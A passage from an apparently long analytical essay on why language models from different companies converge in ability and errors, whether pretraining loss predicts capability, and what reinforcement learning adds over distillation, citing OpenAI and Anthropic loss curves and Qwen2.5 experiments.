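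Hints about results spread between laboratories. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI started its work on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow on September 1, after its researchers heard rumours that two of the Millennium Prize problems had been solved. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge had made their own breakthrough on August 15. They had used Claude and OpenAI's Codex heavily, according to the software developer Simon Willison, and they later learned that OpenAI was using a similar approach on a related problem. OpenAI denies having seen their work. Even a rumour with no mathematics in it helps a company decide where to spend its money. OpenAI put about 10,000 agents on the problem, at a cost of millions of dollars.

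An OpenAI model disproved the Erdős unit-distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart and had been open since 1946. Anthropic's staff then gave the problem to isolated copies of Claude Mythos, which also solved it, often by a different route, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos reportedly solves OpenAI's landmark Erdős problem*. The staff already knew that a model could solve it, so this was not a separate discovery. But a different proof is better evidence of a separate ability than an identical one, since a copied idea would have produced the same proof.

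### What counts as the same model?

All of these comparisons assume some standard for calling two models the same. Glukhov (2026), in *Position*, argues that neither a model's behaviour nor its internal structure can provide one. Tests can show that two models behave differently, but because any set of tests is finite, they can never establish that the models behave the same. Internal structure cannot settle the question either, because many different sets of parameters compute the same function. For example, engineers can reorder a network's neurons or rotate the space in which it represents words without changing any output, and the rotations alone give infinitely many versions.

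Glukhov thinks people can still compare models, but should state which differences count and how much difference they will tolerate. The choice of standard has legal consequences, since the EU's AI Act requires developers to make certain systems identifiable and traceable, and a retrained or compressed model may be "the same" by one standard and new by another.

The argument about behaviour is strongest where someone may have hidden something. For ordinary use, random sampling is quite informative. If two models agree on all of n questions drawn at random from a population, then with 95 percent confidence they disagree on fewer than about 3/n of that population, or one in a thousand when n is 3,000. This bound applies only to the kind of questions sampled. It does not rule out a rare trigger that an adversary planted, or differences on unfamiliar cases like those found between identically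 trained copies of BERT. In what follows, "alike" means alike on the tests people have run.

### Explanation 1: the same text and the same objective

Companies pretrain on largely overlapping text from the web, books and code, and all of them train the model to predict the next token. This objective has a single best solution. If p is the true distribution of the next token and q is the model's prediction, then

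expected loss = entropy of p + D(p‖q)

The entropy is the lowest possible loss. D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the excess loss, and it is zero only when q equals p. As two models approach p, they must also approach each other. By Pinsker's inequality, the share of probability that would have to move to turn one model's prediction into the other's, averaged over contexts, is at most √(D₁/2) + √(D₂/2). If both models have an excess loss of 0.02, this limit is 0.1 + 0.1, or 20 percent. If both reduce it to 0.005, the limit falls to 10 percent.

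This accounts for shared mistakes as well as shared knowledge, because models are trained to predict the text, including its popular misconceptions. It fits the findings that more accurate models make more similar errors and that, in repeated runs, larger models became more alike late in training. Goel and colleagues also saw signs that an unusual architecture, Mamba, may not be enough to make a model's errors much more distinctive, as one would expect if the training text matters more than the architecture.

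But the bound is an average over all text, and advanced mathematics or virology is a tiny part of that. Two models could satisfy the bound and have very similar loss even if only one of them can write a proof. The companies also filter and weight their text differently, which gives each a somewhat different p. And reinforcement learning replaces the objective altogether. If models converge under reinforcement learning, it is because the companies choose similar tasks to reward, which is again the contingent version of the general factor.

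### Explanation 2: one world behind the data

The Platonic representation hypothesis (Huh et al., 2024) holds that networks trained on different data, even different kinds such as pictures and text, converge on the same representation of the world as they improve. A photograph of a red ball and the words "red ball" are both effects of the same object. A network that has to predict many such effects does best by representing their common cause. The more tasks the network must handle, the fewer representations work for all of them.

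One way to test this is to give two networks matched inputs, such as photographs and their captions. For each item, the researcher lists the other items that each network represents as most similar to it, then counts how many appear on both lists. The method doesn't require matching individual neurons, so the rotations that are a problem for Glukhov don't affect it. Goel and colleagues report that Huh's group found the representations of vision models converging with each other and with those of language models. Kim and colleagues cite two later studies that also suggest convergence. One translated between the text representations of different models, and the other found consistent activity at similar depths across several networks.

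Unlike the first explanation, this one also covers networks that never saw the same data, but the evidence for it is weaker than its name suggests. In the comparison of vision with language models, the overlap between the lists of neighbours rose with ability but reached only about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap was noise or real difference. Some other similarity measures rise automatically when networks have many neurons and the test has few examples, so a study of increasingly large networks needs a baseline with shuffled pairs to show that the rise is real. Pictures with matching captions are also a favourable case, since the captions were written to describe what is visible.

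Networks with similar representations may also differ in ability. Two networks may place dogs near wolves in the same way, for example, but only one may be able to plan a chemical synthesis. The hypothesis makes it less surprising that models from different laboratories converge on general knowledge, but it has little bearing on skills that depend on long sequences of correct steps.

### Explanation 3: some solutions are easier to hit

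A huge number of parameter settings would fit the training data. They don't all compute the same function, and some functions correspond to far more settings than others. If training ends at a more or less random one of the settings that fit, it will nearly always find a function that accounts for a large share of them.

A simplified calculation shows how lopsided the shares can be. Suppose a function needs certain parameters to lie within a particular 1 percent of their range and leaves the rest free. Every additional parameter that has to be exact divides the function's share by 100. A function that needs ten more exact parameters than another gets a share 10^20 times smaller, and random luck will never find it. Functions that need few exact settings tend to be simple, so different runs should arrive at similar, simple solutions. (The reordering of neurons does not create this preference.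 A layer of ten neurons has 3.6 million orderings, but that multiplies the count for nearly every function alike.)

Mingard and colleagues tested the idea in *Is SGD a Bayesian Sampler?* (SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, is the standard method for adjusting a network's parameters). They trained small networks many times and recorded how often each function appeared, identifying a function by the labels it gave to a small test set. They compared these frequencies with the estimated probability of getting each function by drawing parameters at random and keeping only those that fit the training data. The two were closely related over many orders of magnitude.

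If this holds for large models, the details of the training method matter little, because the shape of the space mostly determines the result. It would also explain how repeated runs produce networks that have very different parameters yet make similar predictions.

But the experiments used small classifiers, and nobody can measure these shares for a language model with hundreds of billions of parameters. The theory also doesn't easily explain why some copies of BERT learned a shortcut and others a more general rule. Either both solutions had a substantial share of the space near the pretrained network, or the order of the examples steered training toward one of them. Different companies also build different networks, so each searches a different space. For the theory to explain why their models agree, the same functions must be easy to find in all of those spaces, which is plausible for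 simple functions but unproven for something like competence in software engineering.

### Explanation 4: the companies copy each other

All three explanations so far would apply even if companies had no contact with one another. But companies read the same papers and hire each other's staff, and some, like the K2 Team, publish whole training recipes. A group of OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, as Murgia recounts in *Can AI's leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?*, and the two companies have competed for talent ever since.

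Distillation is the most direct channel, because it transfers a model's particular answers along with the method. In *AI #192*, the newsletter writer Zvi listed "massive fraudulent distillation" among the events of one week in autumn 2026, along with a flaw OpenAI had fixed in its API. Distillation can also be unintentional. Chatbots have written a good deal of the text now on the web, so anyone who trains a model on that text is training it partly on their outputs.

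Copying can explain agreement between models that the other explanations can't. On the Helm leaderboard, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 each got about 22 percent of the questions wrong. When both were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 99.87 percent of the time, differing on only about 4 of some 3,100 questions. Two Llama models known to be related agreed 97 percent of the time. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between the Google and Writer models. Training two networks separately on the same task wouldn't make them agree that closely on wrong answers, so a common origin or a mix-up in the leaderboard's records is far more likely.

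Goel and colleagues also found that the trend toward shared errors is stronger in models with instruction training than in base models. Copying would produce this pattern, since developers often generate instruction data with another company's model, but so would developers rewarding similar behaviour in similar ways. The researchers excluded pairs of models from the same developer to avoid the effects of distillation, but this does not rule out distillation between companies.

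Researchers have found convergence where copying was impossible, which is evidence against copying as the main cause. Mao and colleagues trained thousands of image classifiers in different ways, and the classifiers took similar paths without learning from each other. Copying alone would also keep followers permanently behind the company doing the original work, yet the leading companies repeatedly overtake one another. Even though Anthropic has its roots in OpenAI, its models' strengths are almost the opposite of OpenAI's on the one dimension that remains after accounting for general capability.

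### What secrecy would change

The four causes can operate together, and the observations above fit a mixture of them. But the causes lead to different predictions about what would happen if companies stopped publishing, guarded their models against distillation and kept staff from taking methods to competitors.

If the text, the world or the shape of the parameter space causes the convergence, a company working in isolation will still develop roughly the same abilities, given enough data and compute. Keeping a dangerous capability secret would then delay its spread only until rivals found it themselves. If copying causes the convergence, secrecy would make followers fall behind or develop different strengths. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers would be about twice as far behind without American progress to build on. This suggests that copying has a large effect on timing, but the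 estimate assumes that these developers would eventually reach the same abilities.

Secrecy is also a limited barrier. A company can hide its method but still reveal that a result is possible, through an announcement or a leaked rumour. The Navier–Stokes case suggests that this may be enough to prompt a competitor to start work on the same problem within days.

The cause of shared mistakes matters to anyone who uses one company's model to check another's. If models learn these mistakes from each other's outputs, a checker trained on text without chatbot outputs should catch errors that today's models miss together. If the mistakes come from the task itself, that checker would make many of them too. Researchers could test this by comparing base models trained only on text from before late 2022, when chatbot outputs were not yet common on the web. If those models agreed on wrong answers, the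 cause could not be distillation from ChatGPT or its successors.

If shared commercial goals make models alike, companies that serve the same customers would go on developing the same skills even in complete secrecy, for as long as they could pay for each one. In Epoch AI's contingent version of the general factor, broad improvement lasts only while growth and investment fund the work. A company short of money would then have to choose which skills to develop, and its models might become less like other companies' models.

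## Does pretraining loss settle what a model can do?

If models from different companies are alike partly because they all learn to predict the same text, then a model's skill at prediction should determine much of what it can do. The strong version of this claim is that a base model's loss predicts its abilities so well that knowing its architecture, amount of data, training method or anything else about its training route would not improve the prediction.

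A weaker and much less controversial claim is that loss predicts ability among models made by the same recipe. Kaplan, who argues against using loss alone to limit AI development, still calls it an excellent research tool because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. People disagree about whether loss also predicts ability across recipes, and how informative it is about a model after post-training.

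### Earlier experiments

Some abilities seemed to emerge only in very large models, until researchers found smaller models that had them too. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) proposed that pretraining loss is a better measure of ability than model size. A small model trained on a lot of text can reach the same loss as a large model trained on less, and models with equal loss performed equally well on a variety of tasks. On certain tasks, models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a threshold, and then began to improve. The threshold appeared with continuous measures as well as with all-or-nothing scoring.

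The experiment shows that the balance between model size and amount of data matters little once the loss is known. It doesn't show whether other parts of the training route matter, because all these models had the same training text, tokenizer and architecture. The thresholds also make capabilities harder to forecast. Models with a loss above the threshold all score at chance, so extending their trend doesn't predict the later improvement.

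*Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (Liu et al., 2022) found that models with the same pretraining loss can differ in how well they do on other tasks. When training continued after the loss had stopped falling, later checkpoints tended to do better. Models trained with standard algorithms did better than models trained with an adversarial one, and larger models did better than smaller ones. In the first two comparisons the models had the same architecture, so they differed only in their parameters. Many parameter settings give nearly the same loss, and standard training appears to favour those that are more useful for other tasks.

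The two papers disagree about model size, probably because their models differed in how close they were to the lowest possible loss. Liu and colleagues saw the differences especially near that optimum, where all models have almost the same loss, so loss can no longer distinguish them. Models trained on huge, varied collections of text are probably well short of that point. If frontier models ever approach it, loss will become a poorer guide to their abilities.

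Later attempts to forecast test scores from loss have had mixed results. A common method is to train a series of small models, fit one curve from size and data to loss and another from loss to accuracy, and extrapolate both. One group applied this method to two models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, with 1 percent of the compute used to train them. The predictions were within 2 points of the true accuracy on four multiple-choice tasks, but missed by 6.9 points on average on four other tasks. Another group pooled published results and found that scaling was predictable only 39 percent of the time, and that seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could completely alter the pattern.

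### How equal loss can hide different abilities

Loss is an average over every token in the test text, and most tokens have little to do with difficult tasks. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the decisive step in a hard argument. Model A gives the right token a probability of 1 percent, which adds 4.6 to its total loss, and model B gives it 90 percent, which adds 0.1. Only B is likely to complete the argument, but its average loss is lower by just 0.00045 (4.5 / 10,000). A could cancel that difference by being very slightly better at predicting punctuation, and the two models would then have equal loss.

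Strengths in different subjects can also cancel out in the average loss. If half the test text is code and half is prose, a model with a loss of 0.7 on code and 2.3 on prose has the same average, 1.5, as a model with 0.9 on code and 2.1 on prose, but the first is probably better at programming.

Long tasks magnify small differences in per-step accuracy. A model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time will complete a 100-step task 37 percent of the time (0.99^100), while a model that is right 99.9 percent of the time will complete it 90 percent of the time. The difference in loss on those steps is only about 0.009. A smooth fall in loss can therefore produce a sudden jump in ability, although this effect can't fully explain the thresholds Du and colleagues found with continuous measures.

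Loss also leaves out part of what a model does in use. When loss is measured, the model predicts each token from the correct preceding text, written by someone else. When it works on a problem, it has to continue from its own output, including its mistakes. Whether it notices and recovers from them can decide whether it solves the problem, but doesn't affect its loss.

Chance can have the same effect. In the Qwen2.5 experiment with 80 random seeds, the runs fell into two groups by ability, even though the distribution of their losses had a single smooth peak.

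### OpenAI's figures

The best evidence for a broad link between loss and ability comes from the figures that OpenAI published in November 2026, with Pachocki's commentary:

| Log-perplexity | Model | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| about 0.99 | GPT-3.5 | fluent conversation |
| about 0.91 | GPT-4 | productive use of chain-of-thought reasoning |
| about 0.76 | a recent model | groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
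| 0.68 to 0.7 | none yet | further transformative capabilities, of an unknown kind |

OpenAI had given its models open mathematical problems for more than a year before the model at 0.76 began to solve them in quick succession. Pachocki also puts the arrival of transformative cybersecurity abilities below 0.8.

Pretraining loss has recently fallen steeply. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines, with a break in February 2026, to the 13 models in OpenAI's data for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and about 0.156 a year after it. At the faster rate, a fall from 0.76 to between 0.68 and 0.7 would take about five or six months. OpenAI attributes most of the acceleration to long-term research and investment in compute, and a smaller part to automation.

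Pachocki's claim is weaker than the strong claim in that, on his account, loss indicates that new abilities are coming but not which ones. He stresses that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which loss, and he doesn't know what will appear next. A list, made afterwards, of abilities and the losses at which they appeared can't show that another route to a loss of 0.76 would have produced the same mathematical ability.

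Another problem is that nearly everything about these models improved over time, including their post-training methods. Zvi accepts that lower loss and better mathematical performance came together, but questions how strong the correlation is and whether one caused the other. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, finds it striking how well loss still tracks practical performance, but would like to see the same figures plotted against training compute. Such a plot would help separate the effect of better methods from that of more compute.

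Pachocki himself gives four caveats. Losses from different companies are hard to compare, and nobody knows how low the loss can go. Perplexity does not correspond directly to any task people care about. It also does not reflect advances outside pretraining, most notably chain-of-thought reasoning, which greatly increases a model's abilities without reducing its perplexity.

It is hard to say how large an improvement is when the floor is unknown. If the floor were 0.6, the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would have removed about half of the avoidable error, and a further fall to 0.68 would remove half of what remained. If the floor were 0.3, the same two steps would remove only about 25 and 17 percent. Pachocki expects that progress will look slower as loss nears the floor, but that each small drop will bring a larger increase in intelligence.

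A low loss shows only that a model predicts the text well, including the misconceptions in it. According to PYMNTS, Google DeepMind researchers point out that it does not prove the model is accurate.

### Tokenizers and test texts

OpenAI's curve is nearly flat over the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Zvi takes this to mean that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, almost all of the company's progress came from post-training and the move to reasoning models. But the philosopher Toby Ord is concerned that the curve's shape is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. Zvi doubts this but thinks it possible, and notes that there is little test text.

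A tokenizer change could have made part of the curve look too flat. Starting with GPT-4o, OpenAI used a tokenizer with about twice the vocabulary, and it is unclear whether the published figures correct for this. A tokenizer with a larger vocabulary usually divides a text into fewer, longer tokens. Each token then carries more information and is harder to predict, so the average loss per token rises even if the model predicts the whole text equally well.

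Suppose a test text of 1,000,000 bytes makes 300,000 tokens with the old tokenizer, and a model has a loss of 0.91 per token. The total loss is 273,000. If a new tokenizer makes 285,000 tokens from the same text and the total doesn't change, the loss per token becomes 273,000 / 285,000, or 0.958. The 5 percent drop in the number of tokens raises the loss per token by 0.048, more than the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5.

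If OpenAI did not correct for the change, its models improved more between GPT-4 and GPT-4o than the curve shows. The change came long before the steep fall in 2026, so it can't explain that fall, though it could be explained if OpenAI changed its tokenizer or test again.

Bits per byte would solve this particular problem. The measure divides the total loss by the length of the text in bytes, which is the same for every tokenizer, and converts natural logarithms to bits:

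bits per byte = (loss per token × number of tokens) / (number of bytes × ln 2)

Both tokenizers in the example give 273,000 / 693,000, or about 0.39 bits per byte.

The choice of test text would still matter. Because OpenAI's test text is code, a model trained on more code may improve on the test without improving as much at anything else. Pachocki concedes that how well GPT-2 and GPT-3 predict code is a poor guide to their general abilities because of what OpenAI trained them on. A fixed private text also becomes less reliable if later training data includes similar code, even when the exact test files are kept out. Outsiders can't check how much this has affected OpenAI's results.

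Microsoft has provided the only direct comparison between companies. With OpenAI's permission, it tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's text and reported a log-perplexity of 0.819, close to that of the base model for GPT-5.6 Sol. The two numbers are comparable because MAI-2 uses the same tokenizer as OpenAI's models. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI division, called access to OpenAI's test a special case and suggested that other companies might need to measure loss in bits per byte and use new test texts.

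The Microsoft result shows that two companies can reach similar loss on one body of code. Testing the strong claim would also require comparing what the two base models can do after similar post-training.

Models trained on very different data may also be comparable. Researchers have found simple curves that relate the losses of models trained with the same compute on different datasets, even when one dataset was all code and another had none. But if comparing models requires such a curve, their raw losses alone don't settle what they can do.

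### Same loss, different scores

Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve in December 2026. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, notes that only the curve's shape can be compared with OpenAI's. Anthropic's curve also supports a broad link between loss and ability. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an unreleased model from November had a much lower loss than its predecessors and clearly exceeded Claude Fable 5.2 on the combined capability score.

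Kaplan's comparison of individual models points the other way. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives these figures, with capability measured on the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly equal for all three Sonnets | 130 |
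| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | nearly equal for all three Sonnets | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | nearly equal for all three Sonnets | 140 |

The score rose by 22 points from GPT-4o to o3, while loss barely changed. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of this gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four OpenAI models but scored 12 points below o3, so a limit based on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 first.

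Lower loss still seems to have helped. GPT-4.5, whose loss was 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's, scored 10 points higher. If better pretraining produced that whole gain, and scores rose linearly as loss fell, a developer would have needed to lower loss by about 0.06 to match o3's 22-point gain. At the rate loss fell before 2026, that would have taken almost three years, whereas o3 came out eleven months after GPT-4o. This is a rough calculation from two models whose post-training also differed.

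AECI scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's public index, because Anthropic adapted Epoch AI's method and added hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, with few links between the internal and public results. The public index nevertheless shows the same pattern. Epoch AI puts o1 at 142.7 and o3 at 147.1, and their confidence intervals don't overlap. It also found that the best scores rose by 14 points a year for reasoning models, compared with 6 for other models.

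Some of the gain may come from inference compute, since o1 and o3 write long chains of thought before answering. Testing GPT-4o and o3 with the same compute per question would show how much of the 22 points came from training.

### Is loss a ceiling?

The two sets of figures are consistent if pretraining loss limits what a model can do and post-training determines how close the model gets to that limit. GPT-4o would then have been far below the limit for its loss, and GPT-4.5 far below a slightly higher one, while o3 came closer to the limit for its base model. In Raschka's similar account, pretraining supplies knowledge, post-training gives the model access to it, and the surrounding software lets the model apply it.

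This view has some support. A base model that sometimes solves harder problems gives reinforcement learning more to reinforce. OpenAI's experience with mathematics also fits, since it had tried for more than a year to get comparable results from earlier models and failed. But OpenAI was also improving its post-training during that time, and a different method might have got those results from a model with higher loss.

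Kaplan concludes instead that loss tends to give a lower bound on capabilities but no upper bound. A model with a low loss will probably be good at many things after ordinary post-training, but we can't infer from the loss how much better it could become.

We can't tell from the published data which of these views is right. A ceiling is the best result that any post-training could get from a base model, while each row in Kaplan's comparison shows what one company achieved at one time. An estimate of the ceiling for a loss of 0.90 based on GPT-4o would have been at least 22 points too low, as o3's result later showed. We have no reason to assume that o3 reached the ceiling either.

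Separating the effects of pretraining and post-training would take two kinds of experiment. The first applies different post-training to the same base model. Kaplan's comparison comes close to this if GPT-4o, o1 and o3 share a base model, as their nearly equal losses suggest. The second applies the same post-training, with the same compute, to base models with different losses. OpenAI's and Anthropic's published figures include no experiment of the second kind. If weaker base models always stopped improving at a lower level no matter how long post-training continued, that would be much better evidence for a ceiling than a curve of successive releases.

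The idea of a ceiling also needs a limit on what counts as elicitation. If every ability that appears during post-training counts as latent in the base model, no result could contradict the theory. A developer could teach a poor base model almost anything with enough further training, which could include predicting more text. A ceiling is therefore only meaningful for a stated amount and kind of post-training, and it will move when someone finds a more efficient method.

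## Can different post-training methods produce the same skill?

Researchers can look for a ceiling by applying several post-training methods to the same base model and seeing whether they stop at about the same level. Mathematics and programming suit this test because a program can check the answers. Many researchers have started from the same family of open models, Qwen2.5, so their results are roughly comparable.

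### Reinforcement learning, distillation and a thousand examples

DeepSeek made the most direct comparison in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), its paper on the R1 reasoning model. It trained two copies of the 32-billion-parameter base version of Qwen2.5. The first went through RL on mathematics, programming and science questions for more than 10,000 steps, each with 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, or over 5 million attempts in total. DeepSeek fine-tuned the second, without RL, on about 800,000 examples generated with R1, roughly three quarters of them worked reasoning.

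| Test | RL on the base model (%) | Fine-tuning on R1's outputs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (contest mathematics) | 91.6 | 94.3 |
| AIME 2024 (harder contest mathematics) | 47.0 | 72.6 |
| AIME 2024, most common of 64 answers | 60.0 | 83.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 55.0 | 62.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2 | 57.2 |

The copies score within 3 points of each other on MATH-500 but 26 points apart on AIME. Running only MATH-500, the easier test, would have made the two methods look interchangeable.

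Distillation still depended on RL here, because R1 had learned to reason largely through RL on a 671-billion-parameter base model. The experiment shows that a 32-billion-parameter model can become more skilled than this amount of RL made it, but not that imitation could have produced the skill originally.

DeepSeek published training costs for R1 but not for the two smaller models, so their compute can only be estimated roughly. DeepSeek trained the distilled model on the 800,000 examples, which contain about 4.3 billion tokens, and went through them two or three times. At 6 operations per parameter per token, that took about 2 × 10^21 FLOP. For this kind of RL, a reasonable estimate is 8 operations per parameter per token: 2 to write the attempt, 2 to compare it with an earlier version of the model and 4 to adjust the parameters. If the attempts averaged 5,000 tokens, the RL run took about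 7 × 10^21 FLOP, roughly three times as much as distillation, and the resulting model scored lower. But the distillation estimate leaves out the 147,000 GPU hours that DeepSeek used for R1's own post-training.

Fine-tuning on far fewer examples can produce part of the gain. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 questions with worked reasoning. The model scored 50 percent on AIME 2024, and 57 percent when the researchers made it reason for longer by adding "Wait" whenever it was about to stop. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the score of 50 percent is about one problem better than the 47 percent from 5 million RL attempts. *LIMO* (2025) reports 57.1 percent on AIME and 94.8 percent on MATH after fine-tuning on 817 examples.

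A thousand examples can't teach a model much mathematics. *LIMO* names two conditions for training on so few to work. The model must have learned the subject in pretraining, and the examples must show good chains of reasoning. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), Gemini generated the chains for the first version of s1, and DeepSeek-R1 generated them for the second. The s1 model also started from an instruction-tuned version of Qwen, which Alibaba had already post-trained. Training on the small dataset was therefore only the last and cheapest stage of a long training process.

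RL can also work with less data than developers usually use. *LIMR* (2025) found that 1,389 well-chosen problems worked as well as the full set of 8,523. RL can also add to the gains from distillation. In *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models* (2025), a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters that was already strong from distillation improved further with RL, reaching 39.3 percent on AIME 2024. DeepSeek's distilled model of that size, which had no RL, scored 28.9 percent.

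### Reliability and reach

A score from single attempts, known as pass@1, mixes how many problems a model can solve with how reliably it solves them. Researchers separate the two by allowing many attempts. If a model solves a problem in a fraction p of its attempts, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model solves a problem in 2 percent of attempts, it has about a 99.4 percent chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. A model's pass@k on a test is its chance of solving a problem at least once in k attempts, averaged over all the problems.

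Training can push pass@1 and pass@k in opposite directions. Suppose a base model solves each of ten problems in 2 percent of attempts. Its pass@1 is 2 percent and its pass@256 is 99.4 percent. After RL, it solves eight of the problems in 60 percent of attempts and never solves the other two. Its pass@1 rises to 48 percent, but its pass@256 falls to 80 percent.

At large k, the measure can count lucky guesses as solutions. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a model that guessed evenly among them would find the answer to about 23 percent of the problems within 256 attempts. Guessing matters less on programming tests, because a random program almost never passes them. Even at large k, the measure can also miss problems that a model is able to solve. A model that solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts on average will fail all 256 attempts 97.5 percent of the time.

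### Does reinforcement learning add anything new?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with their RL-trained versions using pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. They tested Qwen2.5 models (7 to 32 billion parameters) and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics, and other models on programming and questions about images. The RL versions did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and then overtook them somewhere between tens and hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percent more of the problems at 128 attempts. In another comparison, the RL version started nearly 30 points ahead but ended up behind.

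Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the base model's correct answers. The researchers read its reasoning for the 25 hardest school-level problems it had solved, and found at least one sound solution to 24 of them. The base model also gave a fairly high probability to the reasoning that the RL version produced. The researchers concluded that RL makes existing solutions more likely but adds no new ones, whereas distillation can help a model solve new problems with reasoning learned from its teacher. Six RL algorithms gave similar results, so the choice among them seems to matter little.

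The way RL works makes this plausible. In the algorithm that DeepSeek used, GRPO, each attempt at a question gets a score r, and the update depends on how that score compares with the other attempts at the same question:

advantage = (r − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

If 4 of 16 attempts at a problem are correct, each correct one has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, so the update makes the correct solutions more likely. If all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the problem provides no training signal about correctness. If the model solves a problem in 2 percent of attempts, about 28 percent of 16-attempt groups contain at least one success. If it succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, about one group in 600 does.

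But RL could still help a model solve new problems indirectly. Practice on problems it can sometimes solve may improve a step that harder problems also need, so the model begins to solve some of those too. This would take time, and many of the RL runs that Yue and colleagues tested were short. Liu and colleagues replied in *ProRL* (2025) that prolonged RL does expand what a model can solve. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) also cites evidence that models can produce solutions after RL that were absent from the base model. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes a similar case for RL with a planned sequence of problems.

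Studies from 2026 confirm the basic pattern in short runs. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), RL corrected a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model's answers to 29 school-level problems, all of which the base model could already solve within 64 attempts. Most of the improvement came from formatting, though longer training added a modest gain in reasoning. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that RL changed the model's outputs but not its internal representation of arithmetic errors.

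Averages can hide gains and losses that cancel out. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) reports that a model trained with GRPO could no longer solve 6.3 percent of the problems the base model could solve and newly solved 5.4 percent. Some of these changes are probably noise. A model that solves a problem in 0.3 percent of attempts has a 54 percent chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts, so if researchers tested the same model twice, it would appear to gain about a quarter of such problems and lose another quarter.

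*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) has better evidence that RL can add solutions. It attributes falling pass@256 scores to overtraining on problems the model can already solve, which makes its answers less varied and can conceal new abilities. When the researchers limited updates to problems with no successes in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's level on two benchmarks. Such problems are hard but not impossible for the model, so the result fits the idea that RL extends a model's abilities by training it on problems it can only just solve. Ordinary RL may fail to do this because it trains mostly on other problems.

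*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) investigates what the improvement consists of, using a Qwen3 base model with 4 billion parameters and 120 AIME problems. RL raised the model's pass@1 from 10.0 to 19.3 percent, but at 256 attempts the two versions tied at about 61 percent. The researchers then had the base model write the answers, but used the RL version's preferred next token wherever the two models' preferences differed. This replaced only 4 percent of the tokens but recovered 90.5 percent of the gain. Making the base model start with "Alright", as the RL version always did, recovered 35 percent of the gain on its own.

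The remaining choices were harder to imitate. The RL version often wrote "Wait" before checking its work, but when the researchers forced the base model to write it at fixed points, its score fell from 10.0 to 4.5 percent. In the successful answers the researchers examined, about three quarters of the replacements were changes to ordinary words. The researchers suggest that RL may make a model better at detecting when its reasoning has gone wrong, but they did not test this. With 256 attempts at each problem, the combination of the two models solved 67.5 percent of the problems, clearly more than the RL version alone. Its lead over the base model was nearly as large but could be due to chance. The RL version's own pass@256 may therefore understate what it learned, since the same choices solved more problems when combined with the base model's greater variety.

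Fine-tuning and RL can play different roles in producing a skill. In a controlled experiment, *Select and Improve* (2026) fine-tuned models on artificial problems, some easier to solve forwards from the given facts and others backwards from the goal. Some models were trained on only one strategy and others on a mixture. RL then improved the one-strategy models on the problems that suited their strategy, but hardly at all on the rest. The mixed models learned through RL which strategy to use. None of the one-strategy models learned the other strategy through RL, although the models were small and the task was narrow.

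The dispute also depends on what counts as a base model. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a developer's report, notes that current base models can solve difficult tasks without demonstrations, though only in rare attempts. Mid-training now supplies much more worked reasoning, so RL has more to elicit. As a check, DeepSeek applied RL to Qwen2-Math-7B, which was released before the first reasoning models and so could not have copied their reasoning. The resulting model scored 22.3 percent on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9 percent for the ordinary instruction-tuned version. RL can evidently develop long reasoning without examples from another reasoning model, though people may disagree about whether to call the result new.

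My own reading aside, the two sides are closer than their titles suggest.

### Sampling from the base model

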